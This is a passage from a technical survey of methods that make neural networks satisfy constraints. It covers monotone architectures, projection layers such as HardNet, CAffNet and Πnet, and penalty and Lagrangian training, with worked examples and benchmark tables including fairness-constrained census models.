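| Monotone by construction | 0.085 | 100 | 27.6 s |

The network that was monotone by construction took 21% longer to train than the unconstrained one and had a 9% higher training error. The slack variable nearly doubled the training time and raised the error by 23%. Some of the added error is unavoidable for a monotone network, because the target dips and noise puts some points below the ones before them. With a main network better able to represent rapid changes, the slack variable reached an error of 0.071, compared with 0.081 for the network monotone by construction.

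A slack variable does not guarantee the property between the points checked. On the convexity task, it produced no measured violations with two inputs, but some runs failed with three and all failed with four or five. If the second network is too small, the main network underfits. In one test with 256 neurons per layer, the second network's output collapsed towards zero, which forced the main network to predict almost a constant.

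Slack variables are more useful for properties that are hard to build into the architecture. Wiedemann and colleagues fitted 251 daily sets of Nasdaq-100 option prices under conditions that rule out riskless profit. The slack variable left no measured violations and had an error of 0.0069, compared with 0.010 for a penalty, but training took 1.3 hours instead of 1.1. They report no unconstrained result for this task. They recommend architectures with a built-in guarantee wherever a suitable one exists.

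### When a true constraint improves accuracy

As with the three noisy targets in the first section, a constraint that the true function satisfies can correct some of the noise in the training data and lower the error on new data. The benefit should be greatest when there is little data. With 100 measurements at each input, an unconstrained model can average away about nine-tenths of the noise, so a constraint has little left to correct.

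COMET provides the most direct evidence. The table shows its effect on test data. The Boston task is to predict house prices, which should fall as crime rises, and the Adult task is to predict whether a person has a high income. The middle column shows the results of correcting the unconstrained network's predictions without retraining it.

| Dataset (approximate number of examples) | Unconstrained | Corrected only | Retrained and corrected |
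|---|---|---|---|
| Auto MPG (400), error | 9.33 | 9.63 | 8.81 |
| Boston (500), error | 14.37 | 14.02 | 11.07 |
| Heart disease (300), accuracy | 85% | 85% | 86% |
| Adult (49,000), accuracy | 84% | 84% | 84% |

Correction alone made little difference, so most of the improvement came from using the constraint during training. The error on Boston fell by 23%, although the results varied by about 2 to 3 points between data splits. On Adult, by far the largest dataset, accuracy did not change. Plentiful data may make the constraint redundant, but the comparison does not isolate the amount of data. Results on the small heart dataset also improved very little, and both clear improvements were in predicting numbers, not classes.

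The benefit can also disappear because the method is too conservative. On the same Boston task, the error was 25.89 for min-max networks, an older monotone design built from the minimum and maximum of linear functions, and 14.37 for the unconstrained network. On Auto MPG, the deep lattice network's error was 13.34, against 9.33 for the unconstrained network. If the target function lacks the property, the constraint adds an error that more data cannot remove. Sivaraman and colleagues warn that someone could use their tool to impose monotonicity on features that should not have it.

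## Layers that correct the output to satisfy the constraint

Unlike monotone and convex architectures, which restrict the weights to guarantee a property, a projection layer leaves the weights free and corrects each output. An ordinary network, called the backbone, produces a raw output, and a final step moves it into the set of allowed outputs, usually to the nearest point. This step runs during training as well as in use, so gradient descent adjusts the weights to lower the loss of the corrected output.

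The guarantee covers every input that has an allowed output. It needs no interval bounds, because the layer only has to satisfy the constraint for the current input, whereas DeepSaDe's solver must find weights that work for a whole region. However, a layer that handles one input at a time cannot enforce monotonicity, a Lipschitz bound or any other property that relates outputs at different inputs.

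### From one constraint to several

A single linear constraint has the form a·y ≤ b, where a lists the coefficients and a·y is the weighted sum of the outputs. The nearest allowed point is

y = y_raw − a × max(0, a·y_raw − b) / ‖a‖².

If the raw output meets the constraint, the maximum is 0 and nothing changes. Suppose a household has an income of 2,000 and the network predicts expenses of 1,200, 700, 400, 150 and 50, which add up to 2,500. All five coefficients are 1, so ‖a‖² = 5 and the layer lowers each expense by 100.

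The last expense is now −50, but an expense can't be negative. Resetting it to 0 raises the total to 2,050, so satisfying one constraint violates another. The nearest point that satisfies all the constraints is 1,087.5, 587.5, 287.5, 37.5 and 0, which can't be found with a formula as simple as the one above. Projection layers differ mainly in how they find this point.

### Exact corrections for linear constraints

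OptNet (Amos and Kolter, 2017) makes a quadratic program part of the network. A quadratic program minimises a quadratic function, such as the squared distance to the raw output, under linear constraints. The solution is exact up to the solver's numerical precision. To train the backbone, OptNet differentiates the equations that the solution satisfies, so gradients need not pass back through every step of the solver.

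The drawback is that OptNet must solve a separate quadratic program for every training example in every pass. *Πnet* (Grontas, Terpin and colleagues, 2025) did not time OptNet, but it tested cvxpylayers, a later package of the same kind. On a problem with 100 outputs, 25 epochs took about 10 minutes with cvxpylayers and 28 seconds with the Πnet layer on a CPU. The fit was almost the same.

HardNet replaces the solver with a formula. Min and Azizan write the correction as

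y = y_raw − Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹r,

where each row of A holds the coefficients of one constraint. The list r contains the amount by which the raw output exceeds each upper limit, with a minus sign for shortfalls below a lower limit and 0 for constraints already met. The formula removes all the violations at once and keeps the weighted sums in the other constraints unchanged.

For example, suppose the constraints are y₁ ≤ 1 and y₁ + y₂ ≤ 3. A raw output of (3, −1) breaks only the first, by 2. HardNet moves the output to (1, 1), which keeps y₁ + y₂ at 2. The nearest allowed point is (1, −1), so HardNet satisfies the constraints exactly but moves the output further than necessary.

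The formula works only if the constraints are independent, so there can't be more constraints than outputs. The household task exceeds this limit, with six constraints on five outputs. The formula fails even for a single output with the constraints y ≤ 1 and y ≤ 2, because AAᵀ has no inverse. Replacing the inverse with a pseudoinverse, the usual substitute, lowers a raw output of 1.5 only to 1.25, which still violates y ≤ 1.

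Zhao, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *CAffNet*, remove this restriction by trying different subsets of the constraints:

1. If the raw output is allowed, keep it.
2. Otherwise, take every subset with no more constraints than there are outputs. For each, move the output to a point where those constraints hold with equality.
3. Discard any candidate that breaks another constraint, and return the remaining one nearest to the raw output.

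The household example has 62 subsets, and the correct answer comes from the one that sets the total to 2,000 and the last expense to 0. When a subset doesn't fully determine the output, a second network learns how far to move along the boundary, so the final output may not be the nearest allowed point. The output is guaranteed to satisfy any number of linear constraints exactly.

Zhao and colleagues trained networks to solve an optimisation problem with five outputs, five inequalities and three equalities. The training loss was the objective being minimised, so they needed no labelled targets. They report no unconstrained baseline, but one would mean little here, since a network can reach a lower objective value than the true solution by breaking the constraints.

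| Method | Average cost | Equalities broken | Training time per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional solver | −0.349 | 0% | – |
| Penalty | −0.176 | 100% | 11.5 ms |
| HardNet with a penalty | −0.318 | 99.98% | 14.9 ms |
| CAffNet | −0.343 | 0% | 1,334 ms |
| CAffNet, fewer subsets | −0.343 | 0% | 746 ms |
| CAffNet with a transformer | −0.158 | 0% | 1,336 ms |

Over the full 10,000 epochs, the penalty network would take about two minutes and CAffNet 3.7 hours. HardNet failed because the task has more constraints than it can handle, but its timing shows that a closed formula adds little time per epoch.

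CAffNet's running time depends on how many subsets of constraints it tries. If each equality counts as two inequalities, this task has 11 constraints and 1,023 subsets to try. The reduced version tries only single constraints and the largest subsets, which leaves 473. With 40 constraints and 20 outputs, the full method would have to try about 619 billion subsets.

On a smaller task, with one output and 50 training examples, CAffNet had a mean squared error of 0.0020, compared with 0.0045 for the penalty network. The errors varied between runs by more than this difference, so CAffNet's better fit may be due to chance. CAffNet took 9.5 ms per epoch, and the penalty network took 4.5 ms.

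### Iterative corrections: DC3 and Πnet

DC3, by Donti, Rolnick and Kolter (2021), handles equalities by completion and inequalities by correction. Suppose the household must spend exactly its income of 2,000 and no expense can be negative. The network predicts four expenses, say 1,200, 700, 400 and 150, and the equality determines the fifth, −450. DC3 then takes gradient steps that reduce the squared violation, recalculating the fifth expense each time. With a step size of 0.05, the first step lowers each of the four expenses by 45, which raises the fifth to −270. After ten steps, the default in DC3, the fifth expense is still −2.7.

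DC3 satisfies the equalities exactly but the inequalities only up to a tolerance. Its loss includes a penalty for the remaining violations. It accepts nonlinear constraints, but its convergence guarantees cover only linear ones.

Πnet finds the nearest allowed point by operator splitting, which divides a hard projection into two easy ones, each onto its own set. For the household, it adds the total to the five expenses as a sixth number. The first set contains every list in which the sixth number equals the sum of the other five, and the second contains every list with non-negative expenses and a total of at most 2,000. Πnet alternates between the two projections using the Douglas–Rachford algorithm, which also keeps track of the raw output so that the sequence approaches the nearest allowed point rather than some other allowed point.

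The constraints may depend on the input, but the allowed set must be convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Πnet returns a point from the set that satisfies the equalities, so these hold exactly after any number of iterations. Inequalities hold up to a tolerance that shrinks with more iterations.

In the main tests, Πnet used 50 iterations in the forward pass and up to 25 in the backward pass, each taking about the same time. When the constraints were not rescaled first, the tuned layer needed 350 forward iterations, and predictions took almost seven times as long. The rescaling took less than a second and the tuning about two minutes.

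Grontas and colleagues compared Πnet with DC3, with a conventional solver, and with JAXopt, a package that solves a quadratic program on a GPU in each pass. The small problem has 100 outputs, 50 equalities and 50 inequalities, and the large one has 1,000 outputs, 500 equalities and 500 inequalities. The times are for a batch of 1,024 predictions.

| Method | Small problem | Large problem |
|---|---|---|
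| DC3 | 0.002 s | 0.025 s |
| Πnet | 0.013 s | 0.280 s |
| JAXopt layer | 0.137 s | 19.4 s |
| Conventional solver | 41.7 s | 10,720 s |

DC3 predicted fastest, but Grontas and colleagues consider its constraint violations and objective values on the large problem too high for any meaningful use. Its training diverged on that problem with default settings, so they had to reduce the correction step to 10⁻⁸, at which the correction can have had little effect. They trained DC3 for 1,000 epochs and Πnet for 50. On the small problem, Πnet came within 0.22% of the solver's objective value after eight seconds of training. Training with the JAXopt layer for only 12 epochs took about 14 hours on the large problem.

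### Nonlinear and non-convex constraints

HardNet++, which Min and Azizan developed with two colleagues in 2026, extends HardNet to nonlinear constraints. At each iteration, it replaces the constraints with linear approximations at the current output, then applies HardNet's formula with a small number ε added to the diagonal of AAᵀ. Without ε, the output can move only parallel to the boundaries of constraints it already meets, and may never reach the allowed set. Adding ε relaxes this restriction and lets the formula work when there are more constraints than outputs.

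With the constraint y² ≤ 1 and ε = 0.3, a raw output of 3 becomes 1.678, 1.151 and then 1.017 over successive iterations. The output approaches 1 but always stays slightly above it.

Min, Azizan and their colleagues prove that violations shrink exponentially under certain conditions, including that ε exceeds L/2, where L limits how quickly the gradient of half the total squared violation can change. They tested the method on planning a vehicle's path around an obstacle, with 50 outputs, 80 constraints, ε = 0.3 and 500 iterations per pass. For the equations of motion as written, L is at least 2, so the theorem would require ε to be above 1. The theorem therefore does not guarantee the small violations found in the test.

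| Method | Average excess cost over a solver | Equations of motion: average / worst violation | Obstacle: average / worst violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty | 24.8% | 0.0085 / 0.209 | 0.00019 / 0.0446 |
| DC3 | 13.6% | 0 / 0 | 0.00021 / 0.0663 |
| HardNet++ | 1.4% | 0.0013 / 0.0578 | 0.00004 / 0.0057 |

HardNet++ planned much better paths than DC3, but only DC3 satisfied the equations of motion exactly. The experiment has no unconstrained baseline or reported training times. Each iteration solves a system of 80 equations, and training also passes gradients back through the iterations.

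Chung and Kousik (2026) object in *ShardNet* that iterative methods for nonlinear constraints guarantee convergence only to within some tolerance, so violations can still occur. The obstacle column in the table supports this. A designer can compensate by aiming slightly inside the boundary, but this excludes some allowed outputs.

ShardNet gives an exact guarantee for non-convex sets made up of convex pieces with flat sides. For example, a vehicle may pass an obstacle on the left or the right, but not take the average of the two paths. A classification network estimates the distance from the raw output to each piece. ShardNet then solves a quadratic program to project the output onto the piece with the smallest estimated distance. A poor estimate can lead it to choose a piece that isn't the nearest, but the output still satisfies the constraint.

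Chung and Kousik trained a very small controller to copy a simple steering rule while keeping a moving object inside a region made of two pieces. Unconstrained training reached an error of 0.000008 but often let the object leave the region. Repairing that network until it was safe raised the error to 0.8, while ShardNet reached 0.3. Part of the increase is unavoidable because the steering rule sometimes breaks the constraint. They do not report training times or the lowest error possible for a safe controller. They identify the projection as the bottleneck when the controller runs.

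An exact projection guarantees safety only if the set it projects onto is safe. In another experiment, the safe region came from a learned network and had thousands of pieces. Every simulated path stayed safe when a verifier had proved the region safe, but 0.667% of paths broke the safety constraints when the region was unverified.

### What universal approximation leaves out

A universal approximation theorem shows that a large enough network can approximate any function in some broad class as closely as desired. HardNet and CAffNet both have a version for constrained functions. If the backbone can approximate any continuous function, then the backbone and layer together can approximate any continuous function that satisfies the constraint.

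Suppose a layer moves each output to the nearest allowed point, and the target is allowed. If the raw output is within 0.01 of the target, the nearest allowed point is at most 0.01 from the raw output, so the corrected output is within 0.02 of the target. The corrected error is never more than twice the raw error, so a more accurate backbone can make it as small as desired.

These theorems mean that the layer causes no lasting loss of fit from conservatism. They do not rule out intrinsic loss, since they cover only targets that satisfy the constraint. They also give no practical limit on how large the network must be, and do not show that training will find the right weights. CAffNet's theorem applies to both backbones in the earlier table, yet the transformer reached a cost of −0.158 and the ordinary network −0.343.

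### Gradients that vanish

Projection can make training harder by removing the gradient. Suppose the constraint is y ≤ 1, the raw output is 3 and the target is 0.5. The layer returns 1, so the squared error is 0.25. Lowering the raw output to 2.9 would still give 1. The gradient with respect to the raw output is therefore 0, and this training example contributes nothing to the weight update, even though a raw output of 0.5 would fit the target exactly. Without the layer, the gradient would be 2 × (3 − 0.5) = 5.

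Other training examples may still change the shared weights and bring the raw output below 1. With several outputs, the projection usually removes only part of the gradient. In the household example with just the income limit, raising all five raw predictions equally does not change the corrected predictions once the total exceeds the limit, but the network can still learn to shift spending from one category to another. The whole gradient vanishes if the number of independent active constraints equals the number of outputs.

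In the example with one output, OptNet, HardNet and ShardNet all give a gradient of 0, and Πnet's gradient approaches 0 as the layer converges. CAffNet's second network can normally move the output along a boundary, but it can't do so here because the boundary is a single point.

DC3 retains some of the gradient because its correction is incomplete, and for a constraint like this, a more accurate correction means a weaker training signal. With a step size of 0.05, ten steps bring the output from 3 to only 1.70 and preserve 35% of the gradient, while fifty steps bring it to 1.01 and preserve 0.5%. HardNet++ with ε = 0.3 preserves 23% per iteration for this constraint, which leaves practically nothing after 500 iterations.

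A small penalty on the raw output's violation can restore the training signal. If the penalty is proportional to the excess over 1, it pushes the raw output down until it falls below 1 and the ordinary gradient returns. Penalising the corrected output would not work, because an exact correction leaves no violation. Training without the layer for the first few epochs would also help in this example, since the full gradient of 5 would then apply.

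### Correcting during training or only afterwards

Adding the layer only after training avoids vanishing gradients, keeps training as fast as usual, and is enough for some tasks. If the allowed set is convex and contains the target, moving the output to the nearest allowed point never increases the squared error. In the example above, it cuts the error from 6.25 to 0.25.

For squared error, a flexible and well-trained unconstrained network predicts the average target for each input. The correction returns the allowed point nearest to that average, which is the best allowed prediction. Training with the layer could therefore improve the result only by making better use of a limited network or limited data.

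This argument fails if the layer does not choose the nearest point. With the constraints given earlier for HardNet and a target of (1, −2), moving (3, −1) to (1, 1) raises the squared error from 5 to 9. The argument also fails for non-convex sets. If y must be at most −1 or at least 1, the layer moves 0.2 to 1, the nearest allowed point. If the target is −1, this raises the squared error from 1.44 to 4.

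Grontas and colleagues argue for using the layer during training because some problems have no solution without the constraint. For example, if the loss is −xy and y must lie between −1 and 1, an unconstrained network can keep lowering the loss for any positive x by raising y. Training then diverges, leaving no sensible output for the layer to correct afterwards.

Even if training converges, the corrected output may be far from the best allowed one. Take two outputs with a loss of 10(y₁ − y₂)² + (y₂ − 2)² and the constraint y₁ ≤ 1. An unconstrained network learns (2, 2). Correcting this after training gives (1, 2), with a loss of 10. The best allowed output is about (1, 1.09), with a loss of 0.91. Training with the layer can find this output, because the gradient with respect to y₂ is still positive at (1, 2), so gradient descent lowers y₂.

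On their small problem, Grontas and colleagues compared a network trained with the layer to one trained with penalties and given the layer only afterwards, so both had the same level of violation. After about eight seconds of training, the objective value was 0.22% above the solver's for the network trained with the layer and 2.2% above it for the network trained with penalties. After 50 seconds, the network trained with the layer had reduced its gap to 0.07%, while further training and tuning did not help the other. Grontas and colleagues suggest that a network trained with the layer learns to anticipate the correction.

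Zhao and colleagues saw a more obvious failure with a wheeled robot that had to reach a goal without hitting three obstacles. When they corrected an unconstrained network's commands only after training, the robot got stuck near an obstacle and never reached the goal. With CAffNet in the training loop, it came close to the goal and broke no constraints. An epoch took 12.0 seconds with CAffNet and 2.9 seconds with a penalty network that hit obstacles. CAffNet's average cost was about twice as high, although some of that increase is unavoidable if a safe route has to go around the obstacles.

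### Exact conservation laws

Physical laws are often equalities, such as the rule that the mass flowing into a pipe junction must equal the mass flowing out. Suppose a network predicts inflows of 5 and 3 and an outflow of 9. The conservation law is y₁ + y₂ − y₃ = 0, so the prediction is off by 1. Moving to the nearest point that satisfies the law changes each value by 1/3, which gives inflows of 5.33 and 3.33 and an outflow of 8.67.

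If the true flows are 5, 3.5 and 8.5, the correction reduces the total squared error from 0.5 to 0.17. For a linear conservation law, the reduction equals the squared length of the correction, provided the true values satisfy the law. The vanishing gradient does no harm here either, because the projection removes only the part of the gradient perpendicular to the set of values that satisfy the law, and the remaining error has no component in that direction.

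Enforcing a fixed linear law takes very little computation. In this example, the correction multiplies the three outputs by a fixed 3 × 3 matrix, which takes nine multiplications. Applying the weights between two hidden layers of 200 neurons each takes 40,000. If the network ends in a linear layer, an engineer can merge the matrix into that layer after training, so predictions take no longer than without the correction.

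Zhao and colleagues list two physics methods of this kind. KKT-hPINN adds projection layers for linear equalities, and ACnet first rewrites nonlinear equalities as linear ones. For example, a law about kinetic energy contains the square of a speed, but becomes linear if the network predicts the squared speed directly. Zhao and colleagues class both methods as exact and closed-form, but do not compare their accuracy or training time with an unconstrained network's.

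Πnet can combine such laws with inequalities. Grontas and colleagues used it to plan vehicle paths under equations that link position, velocity and acceleration between time steps. Πnet satisfies these equations exactly because they are linear, and it satisfies limits on speed and acceleration to within a tolerance. Their longest plan had 750 time steps and about 9,000 variables and constraints. They describe the result only qualitatively and give no unconstrained baseline.

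## Constraints enforced by penalties or Lagrange multipliers

Penalties and Lagrange multipliers can enforce a rule about averages over many people, such as that a lender's model should be about equally accurate for two groups of applicants. A projection layer can't, because it corrects one output at a time. Penalties and multipliers change only the loss, not the architecture, so each training step takes slightly longer than in unconstrained training. But the guarantee is weak, because at best the trained network satisfies the constraint on average, within a statistical margin, and it may still violate the constraint on any single input.

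### The update rules

Let L(w) be a network's average loss with weights w, and G(w) the average of g, so that the constraint is G(w) ≤ 0. A fixed penalty on the violation leads to

minimise L(w) + c × max(0, G(w)),

where the user chooses c before training. Many implementations leave out the maximum and add c × G(w), which also rewards the network for going further below the limit than it needs to.

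Suppose the network has a single weight w, the loss is (w − 3)² and w must not exceed 1. Unconstrained training gives w = 3 and a loss of 0, while the best allowed weight is w = 1, with a loss of 4. Adding c × (w − 1) to the loss gives w = 3 − c/2, which equals 1 only if c = 4. Penalising only the excess over 1 gives w = 1 for every c from 4 upwards. A squared penalty, c × (excess)², leaves a violation of 2/(1 + c), which is 0.2 for c = 9 and 0.002 for c = 999.

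The Lagrangian method replaces c with a multiplier λ that changes during training. It starts at zero, and each step makes two updates:

λ ← max(0, λ + α × G(w))
w ← w − η × gradient of [L(w) + λ × G(w)].

The multiplier λ rises while the network violates the constraint and falls when the network satisfies it with a margin. Its step size is α, and η is the ordinary learning rate. In the example, λ settles at 4, a value that doesn't need to be known in advance.

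The augmented Lagrangian adds a squared term. Lavado, Soares and Micheletti (2023), in *Achieving Constraints in Neural Networks*, give it for a constraint of the form G(w) = 0. Each round minimises

L(w) + λ × G(w) + (ρ/2) × G(w)²

over the weights, then adds ρ × G(w) to λ. With ρ = 18, three rounds reduce the violation in the example to 0.2, 0.02 and 0.002. The squared penalty alone needs c = 999 to get that close, which makes the loss so steeply curved that gradient descent diverges unless η is below 0.001. The augmented Lagrangian allows steps up to 0.1. A larger ρ would need fewer rounds but, as Lavado and colleagues point out, would make each round harder to compute. Soletskyi and Dalrymple's ADMM belongs to the same family.

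In practice nobody minimises fully in each round. Lavado and colleagues make one pass through the data per round, then update λ if the violation has fallen enough and otherwise increase ρ, up to a cap.

### Time per step

A penalised step and a Lagrangian step need nearly the same computation. Both calculate the loss and the constraint and pass one combined gradient back through the network, and the Lagrangian step adds a few calculations for each multiplier. Ramirez and colleagues timed both methods over five runs, but did not time unconstrained training. A small classification task took 5.40 seconds with a fixed penalty and 5.68 seconds with a multiplier, or 5.2% longer. Training a network to use at most half of its parameters took 8.17 minutes with a penalty and 8.30 minutes with a multiplier, or 1.6% longer.

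The squared term in the augmented Lagrangian adds some computation when training uses small batches. If the true average violation is 0 but half the batches give +1 and half give −1, the average of the squares is 1, so training would respond to noise. One remedy is to estimate the violation from one batch and its gradient from another, which requires evaluating the constraint on two batches in every step.

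### A problem that no fixed weight solves

In *Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning*, Ramirez and colleagues argue that for some problems no fixed penalty coefficient gives the right answer, that finding a usable coefficient takes repeated training runs, and that a penalty allows a firm requirement to be traded for performance. The paper's original title, *Adopt Constraints Over Penalties in Deep Learning*, was broader.

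Three candidate models are enough to test the argument about wrong answers. Each has a loss and a constrained quantity that must not exceed 1.

| Model | Loss | Quantity | Loss + c × quantity | Loss + c × excess over 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 4 | 4c | 3c |
| B | 2.5 | 1 | 2.5 + c | 2.5 |
| C | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Suppose training can reach three solutions, A, B and C. A has the lowest loss but breaks the limit. B and C both respect the limit, and B has the lower loss of the two, so B is the right answer. If the training objective is the loss plus a fixed weight c times the limited quantity itself, B has a lower total than C only when c is below 0.5, and a lower total than A only when c is above 0.83. No value of c meets both conditions, so training never selects B. It selects A when c is below 0.75 and C when c is above 0.75.

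Minimising a weighted sum can only find models that no mixture of other models beats, which rules out B. Choosing A a quarter of the time and C the rest gives an average quantity of 1 and an average loss of 2.25, which is lower than B's 2.5.

The plain Lagrangian also fails to select B. For a given λ, it selects the model that minimises loss + λ × (quantity − 1). This expression equals 3λ for A, 2.5 for B and 3 − λ for C. With α = 0.1, λ rises from 0 to 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 while the method selects A. The method then switches to C, and λ falls to 0.8 and 0.7, where it selects A again. From then on it repeats the sequence A, C, C, C, and λ keeps swinging around 0.75.

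For each λ, the smallest of the three values is a lower bound on the best loss the constraint allows. This bound is highest at λ = 0.75, where it reaches 2.25, but the best allowed loss is 2.5. The difference of 0.25 is the duality gap. If the gap is above zero, no multiplier gives the smallest value to the model with the best allowed loss.

A penalty on the excess does select B, for every c above 0.83. So does the augmented Lagrangian, in the form it takes for inequalities:

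loss + [max(0, λ + ρ × (quantity − 1))² − λ²] / 2ρ.

With ρ = 0.5, it picks A, then C twice, then B, where the violation is zero and λ stops moving.

### What is left of the case against penalties

The argument that no coefficient works is correct for a fixed weight on the raw quantity, but it does not apply to penalties on the amount by which that quantity exceeds its limit. It also does not favour the plain Lagrangian, which fails on the same problem. Ramirez and colleagues accept both points. They exclude classical penalty methods, which penalise violations, from their critique. They also report that plain multiplier updates do not converge on their own example, minimising cos(w) while keeping sin(w) below a limit, for w between 0 and π/2. A fixed weight always ends at 0 or π/2, and the plain Lagrangian oscillated or got stuck at one of those ends.

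Training gave the right answer at every limit tested only with damping, which makes the multiplier respond to the current violation as well as the accumulated total. Damping is equivalent to using the augmented Lagrangian. The gradient of its squared term is ρ × G(w) times the gradient of G, so the weights update as if the multiplier were λ + ρ × G(w).

Ramirez and colleagues' point about accountability also depends on the kind of penalty. A weight on the raw quantity leaves the limit out of the formula, so someone can relax the requirement by lowering c and call it tuning. A penalty on the excess includes the limit but still allows the network to exceed it. With c = 0.8, training selects A, whose quantity is four times the limit. Ramirez and colleagues do not object to penalties for soft preferences that have no clear threshold.

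### Searching for a coefficient

The strongest practical argument for multipliers is that they need fewer training runs. Ramirez and colleagues trained a linear classifier on 400 points, half in each class, and required the average predicted probability of class 0 to be at least 70%. They tried the same 20 values, including zero, as fixed coefficients and as step sizes for the multiplier. The penalty used the raw quantity. A selection of the results:

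| Training | Average probability of class 0 | Training accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 49.96% | 99.75% |
| Fixed coefficient 1 | 54.24% | 99.50% |
| Fixed coefficient 2.15 | 74.98% | 74.00% |
| Fixed coefficient 4.6 | 88.89% | 50.25% |
| Lagrangian, step size 0.001 | 59.56% | 96.25% |
| Lagrangian, step size 0.01 | 69.96% | 84.25% |
| Lagrangian, step size 1 | 70.00% | 84.25% |

None of the fixed coefficients brought the result within a percentage point of 70%, but 15 of the 20 step sizes did. The multiplier settled at 1.83, between two of the coefficients they tried, and they concede that a finer search might have found one that works. The experiment therefore shows how much easier it is to choose a step size than a coefficient, but not that no fixed coefficient would work.

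The constraint lowered training accuracy by 15.5 percentage points because the linear model can't assign probabilities freely enough to avoid this. A classifier that gave class 0 a probability of 1 for every point in class 0 and 0.4 for every point in class 1 would average 70% for that class and still classify every point correctly. Even then, the training loss would increase somewhat, because half the predictions have to be less confident.

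The earlier search for a network with half its parameters in use is weaker evidence. Seven runs of 8.17 minutes would take about 57 minutes, compared with 8.30 minutes for one Lagrangian run. But the second of the seven runs already met the limit, using 25.3% of the parameters with a training accuracy of 99.97%. The final network used 50.5%, which is over the limit but within the tolerance of one percentage point, and had an accuracy of 99.99%. Continuing the search is necessary only if the user wants a network close to the limit, and here it improved training accuracy by just 0.02 points.

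Lavado and colleagues found larger differences when they trained image classifiers with constraints on the size and structure of their weights. Over 50 runs with different settings on CIFAR-10, a 13-layer network averaged 88% accuracy with the augmented Lagrangian and 71% with fixed penalties. Poor coefficients lower the fixed-penalty average, so a well-tuned penalty might do much better. Fixed penalties left a smaller constraint violation on this network, 276 compared with 323. The comparison has no unconstrained baseline.

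### Slow and oscillating multipliers

A multiplier can need many steps to reach the right value. In the probability task, the violation starts at about 0.2, so a step size of 0.0001 raises λ by at most 0.00002 per step. At that rate, λ would need at least 91,500 steps to reach 1.83, and the run had 10,000. The network ended at 50.30%, almost the same as with unconstrained training.

With a large step size, the multiplier λ may be far too high by the time the network satisfies the constraint, because λ keeps rising as long as there is any violation. Training then over-satisfies the constraint until λ comes down again. Small batches add to these swings because they give only a noisy estimate of the violation.

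Damping reduces the swings but adds a setting to tune. Ramirez and colleagues say the main obstacle to making constrained training routine is the lack of a method that works without such tuning. If no network can satisfy the constraint, λ never stops growing, so the user can detect the problem.

Oscillation also makes it unclear which network to keep. Some theoretical results apply only when the network is chosen at random from those at different training steps. In the three-model example, that means using A with a probability of one quarter. The constraint then holds on average, but a user who draws A gets a model whose constrained quantity is four times the limit.

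### What is guaranteed on new data

Chamon and Ribeiro's theory, introduced in the first section, covers constraints on averages. Chamon, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses*, restate its definition of successful learning. With probability at least 1 − δ, the network must meet two conditions on the true distribution of the data:

- its loss is within ε₀ + ε of the best that the constraints allow;
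- each constrained average exceeds its limit by at most ε.

More data can make ε as small as desired. The other tolerance, ε₀, reflects the limits of the network and does not shrink with more data. It affects only the loss, so it does not weaken the constraints.

Even with a perfect optimiser, training must tolerate small apparent violations of the constraints. Chamon and colleagues construct a task with two candidate models, where the better model has half the loss of the other and exactly meets two constraints. Sampling error raises the measured value of one constraint and lowers the other by the same amount, so one always appears violated. A learner that requires exact compliance therefore picks the worse model, however many examples it has.

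The theory must also account for the duality gap. Chamon and Ribeiro assume convex losses, and Chamon and colleagues extend the result to non-convex ones. The latter first prove that the gap is zero if the learner can choose any function. The three-model example suggests that this is because a flexible enough function could behave like A on a quarter of the inputs and like C on the rest. If the inputs are alike, its average quantity is 1 and its average loss 2.25, which closes the gap. Chamon and colleagues then bound the error from using a network of limited size and a finite sample. *Solving Differential Equations with Constrained Learning* (2024) likewise attributes the practical success of multipliers to sufficiently expressive models.

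These results assume that training finds good weights. Chen, Wang and Kolar (2020), in *Provably Training Overparameterized Neural Network Classifiers with Non-convex Constraints*, prove that it does in one setting, a sufficiently wide two-layer network. Gradient descent adjusts only the first layer and keeps it within a fixed distance of its starting point. The trained network comes close to the best loss and close to satisfying the constraints. Their theory also covers constraints on error rates, which give no useful gradient because a small change in the weights usually leaves every decision the same. Chen and colleagues therefore update the weights using a smoother upper bound on the error rates, but their guarantee applies to the real error rates.

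A user can also check a finished network on fresh data. Suppose g lies between 0 and 1 and its average must not exceed 0.10. With 10,000 new examples, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of about 0.012 at 95% confidence, so a measured average of 0.087 is low enough to conclude, at that confidence, that the network meets the limit.

### Fairness-constrained training

In *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks*, Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues (2025) trained networks to predict from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. Their first experiment used records for 17,917 people in Oklahoma, grouped as white and non-white. The constraint limited the difference between the two groups' average losses to 0.005.

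The study compared unconstrained training with a fixed fairness penalty and four constrained methods. Two are augmented Lagrangians, one of which adds a smoothing term that keeps the weights near their recent values. The third, the switching method, takes a step to reduce the loss when the constraint holds and a step to reduce the violation when it does not. The fourth, Stochastic Ghost, solves small quadratic programs to choose each step.

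The table gives averages over ten runs. The last three columns measure unfairness on test data, and 0 is perfect. Independence compares how often each group gets a positive prediction, separation makes the same comparison among people with the same true income class, and sufficiency compares how often each group's predictions are right.

| Method | Training error | Test error | Independence | Separation | Sufficiency |
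|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 18.6% | 20.9% | 0.098 | 0.155 | 0.061 |
| Fixed penalty | 19.0% | 21.1% | 0.091 | 0.141 | 0.056 |
| Switching | 19.1% | 21.2% | 0.103 | 0.168 | 0.066 |
| Smoothed augmented Lagrangian | 20.8% | 22.3% | 0.083 | 0.108 | 0.046 |
| Augmented Lagrangian | 21.0% | 24.4% | 0.058 | 0.114 | 0.221 |
| Stochastic Ghost | 23.0% | 23.9% | 0.086 | 0.123 | 0.057 |

The smoothed augmented Lagrangian improved all three fairness measures and raised the test error by 1.4 percentage points, less than the variation between runs. Its training error rose by 2.2 points, so the poorer fit was already present in training. Kliachkin and colleagues consider both augmented Lagrangians the best compromise, but the version without smoothing had a far worse sufficiency score on test data than the unconstrained network.

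Some of this loss of fit may be unavoidable under the constraint. Suppose the best possible loss is 0.35 for one group and 0.45 for a second group, whose incomes are harder to predict. To bring the difference down to 0.005, a network has to raise the first group's loss to at least 0.445, which doesn't improve predictions for the second.

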